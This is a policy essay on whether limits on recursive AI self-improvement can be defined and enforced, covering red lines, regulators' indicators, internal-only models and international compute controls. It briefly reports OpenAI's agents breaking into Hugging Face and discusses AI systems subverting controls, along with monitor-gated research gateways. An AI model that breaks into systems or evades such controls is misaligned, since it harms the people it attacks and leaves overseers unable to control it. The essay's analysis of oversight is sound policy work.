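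Reserved training posts have a mixed record. Large employers in Britain have paid a levy since 2017, and those in England can spend it only on apprenticeships. The number of people starting apprenticeships in England fell by about a quarter in the first full year, and employers spent much of the money on older existing staff. A rule meant to protect beginners would therefore have to reserve the posts specifically for them. Beane's trainees had such posts and still learned little, so the rule would also have to reserve some of the real work for beginners, for example by having a junior engineer diagnose every tenth fault before the agent does.

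Other suppliers kept Windsurf running, but a backup is much less useful if it has even a slight tendency to fail at the same time as the main supplier. Suppose each of two suppliers is unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are unrelated, both will be down together for about one hour a year. If their failures have a correlation of only 0.1, as they might when both depend on a company like Cloudflare, both will be down together for more than nine hours. A smaller model on the hospital's own computers could cover many of those hours.

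Drills show whether these preparations work. When the WannaCry computer virus hit English hospitals in May 2017, the health department had a plan for a cyberattack but had never tested it locally. The National Audit Office found that it was unclear who should lead the response, and the health service had to cancel thousands of appointments. That is one case, and nobody has run a trial comparing hospitals that rehearse working without AI with those that do not. A regulator could start one cheaply by randomly choosing which hospitals begin the drills a year early.

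None of these remedies addresses what Kulveit and colleagues describe. A hospital can test how it copes without its software by switching it off for a day, but a country has no similar way to rehearse an economy in which nobody needs its people's work. Governments could require by law that humans make some decisions, as many countries do with jury verdicts, and could give citizens a lasting share in the income from AI. Nobody has tested whether such arrangements would last once people's labour had lost its value.

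## Can a limit be defined and enforced?

A law that reserves some decisions about AI for people has to state which ones, and inspectors have to be able to check who made them. Both are difficult when AI research is automated. A tool that completes a line of training code helps slightly with the next model, a team of agents might one day build that model unaided, and there is no obvious point between the two at which to set a limit.

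### Where ordinary tools end

Nobody has agreed on which signs of self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring or a pause, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI)* (2026). The think tank expects RSI to come gradually, through many improvements to models, tools and the software that coordinates agents. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell routine development from true RSI and which configurations need stronger safeguards. Focusing on configurations makes sense because the same model can fix a typo or redesign a training run, depending on its permissions.

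A researcher could give an AI agent the training recipe for her company's next model, a test score to improve and a budget of chips. Overnight, the agent would try 300 changes on small models, such as different mixes of data, and keep the 12 that helped. In the morning, she would read its summary and approve the new recipe. This is close to current practice. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reports that an OpenAI employee said the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments that people direct.

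Whether this counts as RSI depends on the definition. It does in the loose sense that Google DeepMind's head used in November. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) requires more: an AI system must propose, implement, evaluate and integrate changes to itself or its successor without human involvement. The agent does not meet that definition, because a person approved the integration. In 2024, a group of international scientists suggested that no AI system should improve itself or another system without "explicit human approval and assistance". The agent complies if one approval in the morning is enough, but not if each change needed its own.

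The dispute is therefore mostly about the approval. If the researcher spends ten minutes on the summary, she has 50 seconds for each accepted change and never looks at the 288 that the agent discarded. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) note that the criteria for the scientists' red line are still unsettled. A regulator could ask for evidence that approval involves real review, for example that reviewers sometimes withhold it and catch flawed recipes planted by colleagues.

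In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in the term refers to. The tuning agent improves a different model rather than itself, and the company could rent a competitor's agent to do this. A law that covered only systems that modify themselves would miss most automated AI research, so an effective law would need to cover work on any model the developer trains.

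One alternative is to give up the single line. 虎嗅网's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site, proposes five levels:

| Level | What the AI system does | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary help with research | No extra limits |
| 2 | Optimises towards a fixed goal | Isolated computers and saved logs |
| 3 | Forms its own hypotheses and changes a model's structure | Restricted resources and compulsory outside tests |
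| 4 | Carries out most of the research process | Special licence and continuous audits |
| 5 | Full RSI | No unsupervised development; joint international evaluation of every experiment |

The tuning agent belongs at level 2, or at level 3 if it is allowed to redesign the model. The boundaries are still vague, especially the word "most" at level 4, but putting a system at the wrong level usually matters less because neighbouring levels have similar rules. Under a single legal limit, the same mistake could make a legal experiment a crime.

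How broad a definition should be also depends on its legal consequences. AB 1 counts RSI as a catastrophic risk that developers must assess. If its definition covered the tuning agent, the developer would have to write an unnecessary assessment. The same definition in a moratorium would stop ordinary research.

### What 25 researchers thought of red lines

People who build these systems also doubt that anyone can define a good limit. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were at universities, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

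Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other AI risk worse. In 17 interviews, people worried that laws, institutions and human understanding would fall behind. Only two interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

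The interviewees were nevertheless divided over red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if crossed. Even supporters saw three problems. First, a precise limit can miss the danger. One forecaster said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the explosion people fear. For instance, a 40-hour limit on the length of tasks an agent can complete is easy to test, but a model could pass that mark in routine programming and still be poor at research. Second, compliance would be hard to verify, and some interviewees thought enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. Third, the limit would have to be well timed, since it would block useful work if set too early and be useless if set too late.

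Almost all of them favoured transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its research. Reporting requirements can be adapted as the technology changes, but reports don't restrict anything unless somebody has authority to act on them. A former frontier researcher described a red line as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". This is a fair defence of crude rules, because a company has less room to dispute whether it has crossed a numerical limit than what a worrying report means, which it can argue about for months.

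The reasons are more informative than the counts. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, about 14%, and those who agreed may worry about the subject more than those who did not. Ten of the 25 came through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews took place almost a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and some participants may have changed their minds since.

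### Indicators a regulator could demand

Whether a company has crossed a limit can depend on which indicator is used. 虎嗅网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that, as of September, AI completed 91.3% of code changes at Google DeepMind, but only 11.9% of merge requests (bundles of changes submitted for acceptance) were fully autonomous. Fully autonomous meant fewer than three rounds of human instruction. Google DeepMind would be over a 50% limit by the first measure and well under it by the second. The second measure is closer to what a regulator wants to know, but staff could lower it by sending each agent a third message telling it to carry on.

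Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, expect every indicator to be imperfect and therefore recommend using several together. They consider four especially promising for confidential reports to governments. Each has a weakness that a regulator would have to allow for:

| Indicator | What a rise might mean | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research spending that goes to computers and other capital | Agents are replacing researchers | More expensive chips raise it too |
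| Division of compute among uses | The company is putting more into research | The company chooses the labels |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | People are handing over important choices | Staff may formally confirm decisions they did not make |
| Incidents in which AI systems subvert controls | Control is weakening | A company that looks less carefully finds fewer |

Evidence from two measures together is harder to dismiss than evidence from one. If AI systems were making more of the important decisions while reviewers found more defects in AI-written work, a regulator would have good reason to intervene. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments could protect trade secrets by collecting some figures as industry-wide totals. Totals would show whether the industry was changing, but a regulator would need a company's own figures to enforce a limit against it.

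Labels matter most for a cap on the share of compute used for research, such as SB 27's. Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee who supports other parts of that bill is worried about this measure. In the earlier example, a 30% cap delayed the lab by a year by cutting its research compute from 60 of its 100 units to 30. If the lab passed off another 10 units of research as something else, it would really use 40, and the delay would fall to log₂(60/40) years, or about seven months.

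A lab could easily label capability research as safety research, since the two overlap. Customer use is easier to verify because sales to real customers leave invoices. But a lab could still sell computing time to a friendly start-up that ran the experiments and licensed the results back. A law would therefore have to count research done under contract as the lab's own.

Inspectors may be able to distinguish a large training run from ordinary customer use by how heavily the chips communicate with each other. This helps less with research agents, because an agent designing an experiment and an agent answering a customer both run a finished model. To tell these apart, inspectors would have to trace individual jobs back to the people who started them. If 10 of the 70 units reported as other uses were really research, an inspector who traced 20 jobs, chosen at random in proportion to their size,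 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one research job. This assumes that the inspector can recognise research and that the job records are genuine.

### Models that never leave the company

Many rules take effect only when a company releases a model. Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper argued in January 2026 that American and European rules can therefore miss systems that companies use only internally. Some rules leave it unclear whether internal use counts, and a one-time assessment can miss changes the developer makes later.

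This gap could grow. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and four expected public release. One argued that research done with $100,000 of compute might otherwise take $1 million in salaries, so selling access would waste the compute. But others said that companies need revenue to satisfy their investors. A company can also sell a weaker version and keep the full model for its own researchers.

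California has closed part of the gap. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and AB 1 would require an assessment before internal use begins.

Internal use has no obvious starting point, because a model in training exists as a series of saved versions, and a developer could describe months of productive research with them as testing. A clearer trigger would be the first time any version receives permission to change the company's shared code or start a training run. The developer's computers can record that moment automatically, and an embedded evaluator can check the record.

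Ginns and colleagues would build enforcement into the research system. Their AI researcher could act only through a gateway, ordinary software that records each action and can block it. The tuning agent could run its 300 trials at full speed, but a change to the next model's training would need a written justification and human approval. A monitoring model from another AI company would check everything that wasn't routine. If a monitor froze the work, only an outside panel could restart it.

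In a test on paper, the design stopped three of five hypothetical incidents before they took effect. One obstacle is commercial, because a developer would have to let a competitor's model monitor its most valuable research. The gateway also controls only the work that passes through it, so inspectors would still have to make sure that the developer had no second cluster elsewhere.

### Limits that cross borders

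A second cluster in another country is harder to find. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an international limit would require governments to prohibit training runs above a certain amount of compute, move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. Governments would also have to let one another check compliance and restrict research that would make the compute threshold obsolete. People could keep using existing models.

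Enforcing a limit looks partly feasible. A few factories make almost all advanced AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But governments may refuse to admit inspectors to military data centres, and each would have to convince its rival that it had no hidden ones.

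Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing without learning a company's secrets. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to check. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Many of the devices did not yet exist or had not faced determined attackers. If neither side trusted the devices, both could switch their chips off and let the other side's inspectors confirm it. Barnett treats that as a last resort because it would also stop useful work.

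Limiting the use of an existing model is much harder than preventing a new one from being trained. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run it. The leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, take up about a terabyte, so copying one over a fast office internet connection would take a little over two hours. Nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. A government can forbid its companies to release more open-weight models like these, but it cannot recall those already released.

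A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining the file, by training its own model on the stronger one's answers, which is called distillation. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported. Reuters reported that one American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. To the extent that Chinese developers depend on distillation, a slowdown in the United States would slow them too, because they would have less to copy, though they could still use the time to catch up.

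The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk but have not agreed on a limit. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. In Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said that he and Xi Jinping agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and according to the Chinese account, AI should remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement contained that agreement. Nothing announced yet restricts automated AI research, sets a threshold or lets either country inspect the other's data centres. The incident channel could be a start, since Barnett recommends that the two governments first exchange simpler information, such as the locations of their large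 data centres.

### Is the window closing?

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long wanted AI development halted. He argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. He lists 15 developments that would weaken a limit. He judges five of them almost impossible to reverse, including better training methods and the creation of a dangerous model, and four reversible, including a government's refusal to accept inspections.

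Much of the argument rests on falling compute needs. Estimates of how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability range from threefold to 60-fold a year. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today and inspectors can find any cluster of more than 1,000. If the need falls by a factor of *g* each year, and training runs take as long as before, then

years until the model fits on *n* chips = log(100,000 / *n*) / log(*g*)

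| Yearly fall in compute needed | Until 1,000 chips are enough | Until one chip is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 10.5 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 5 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.8 years |

Governments could slow this decline by restricting research. Relatively few people can now advance the frontier, so inspectors could track them and interview them about their work. If AI systems can do the same research, inspectors will learn much less from those interviews, and a developer can copy an automated researcher onto any machine that can run it. Barnett adds that governments should act early because nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late.

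The same figures also suggest that a compute limit gets weaker every year, even if governments introduce it early. At the fastest rate in the table, a limit introduced today would fail in little more than a year unless governments also restricted research. This is a serious objection to a permanent ban that relies on counting chips, but a weaker one to pacing, whose supporters want only a year or two. They lose that time if they wait until a dangerous model needs only 1,000 chips, which is a reason to introduce a temporary limit early. A permanent limit would require control over research that no government has yet shown it can exercise.

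Acting early is also risky because, as the interviewees pointed out, a rule written too soon may restrict the wrong thing. Most of Barnett's recommendations avoid this risk by gathering information or developing tools, such as tracking chips, reporting capabilities and research on monitors. These measures would be useful even if governments never imposed a limit.

One recommendation is to restrict small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encourage them to rent computing over the internet instead. This would make chips easier to locate, but a hospital could no longer buy the hardware to run a backup model. Licensing small purchases and recording where the chips are would keep most of the benefit while letting the hospital keep a backup.

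It is also unclear how much of the window remains. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop one that could directly cause a catastrophe, but he assumes that existing models are safe enough to keep running. METR's staff thought that AI accounted for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Someone who reads "substantially" broadly could conclude that a model meeting Barnett's definition already exists, and that governments should now monitor use as well as training.

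### What governments can enforce now

The easiest rules to enforce apply to a company within a government's reach and concern an event that leaves a record. California, New York and Illinois have already enacted requirements for transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress could still override some state rules. Other limits need tools that exist only in part, and for some nobody has a credible method:

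| Enforceable now | Enforceable with new tools | No known way to enforce reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans and incident reports | A cap on research compute, with reliable records of what each job was for | Deletion of every copy of a model |
| Risk assessment before release or recorded internal use | A speed limit, with a measure of capability that companies cannot easily game | Recall of open-weight models |
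| Outside examiners at known developers | A requirement for meaningful human approval, with tests of the reviewers | A ban on AI research that runs on small private clusters |
| An order to shut down a known domestic data centre | An international limit on large training runs, with trusted chip monitors | Proof that a rival government has no secret research programme |

A limit can count as "enforceable now" even if some violations would go undetected. A company can leave an incident out of its report, but investigators can question its staff, read its records and take it to court, as they do in other industries.

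The right-hand column affects when a limit has to begin. If a model would be too dangerous for anyone to use, governments cannot plan to let a company train it and order its deletion later. They would have to prevent the training run while training such a model still requires a data centre large enough to find.
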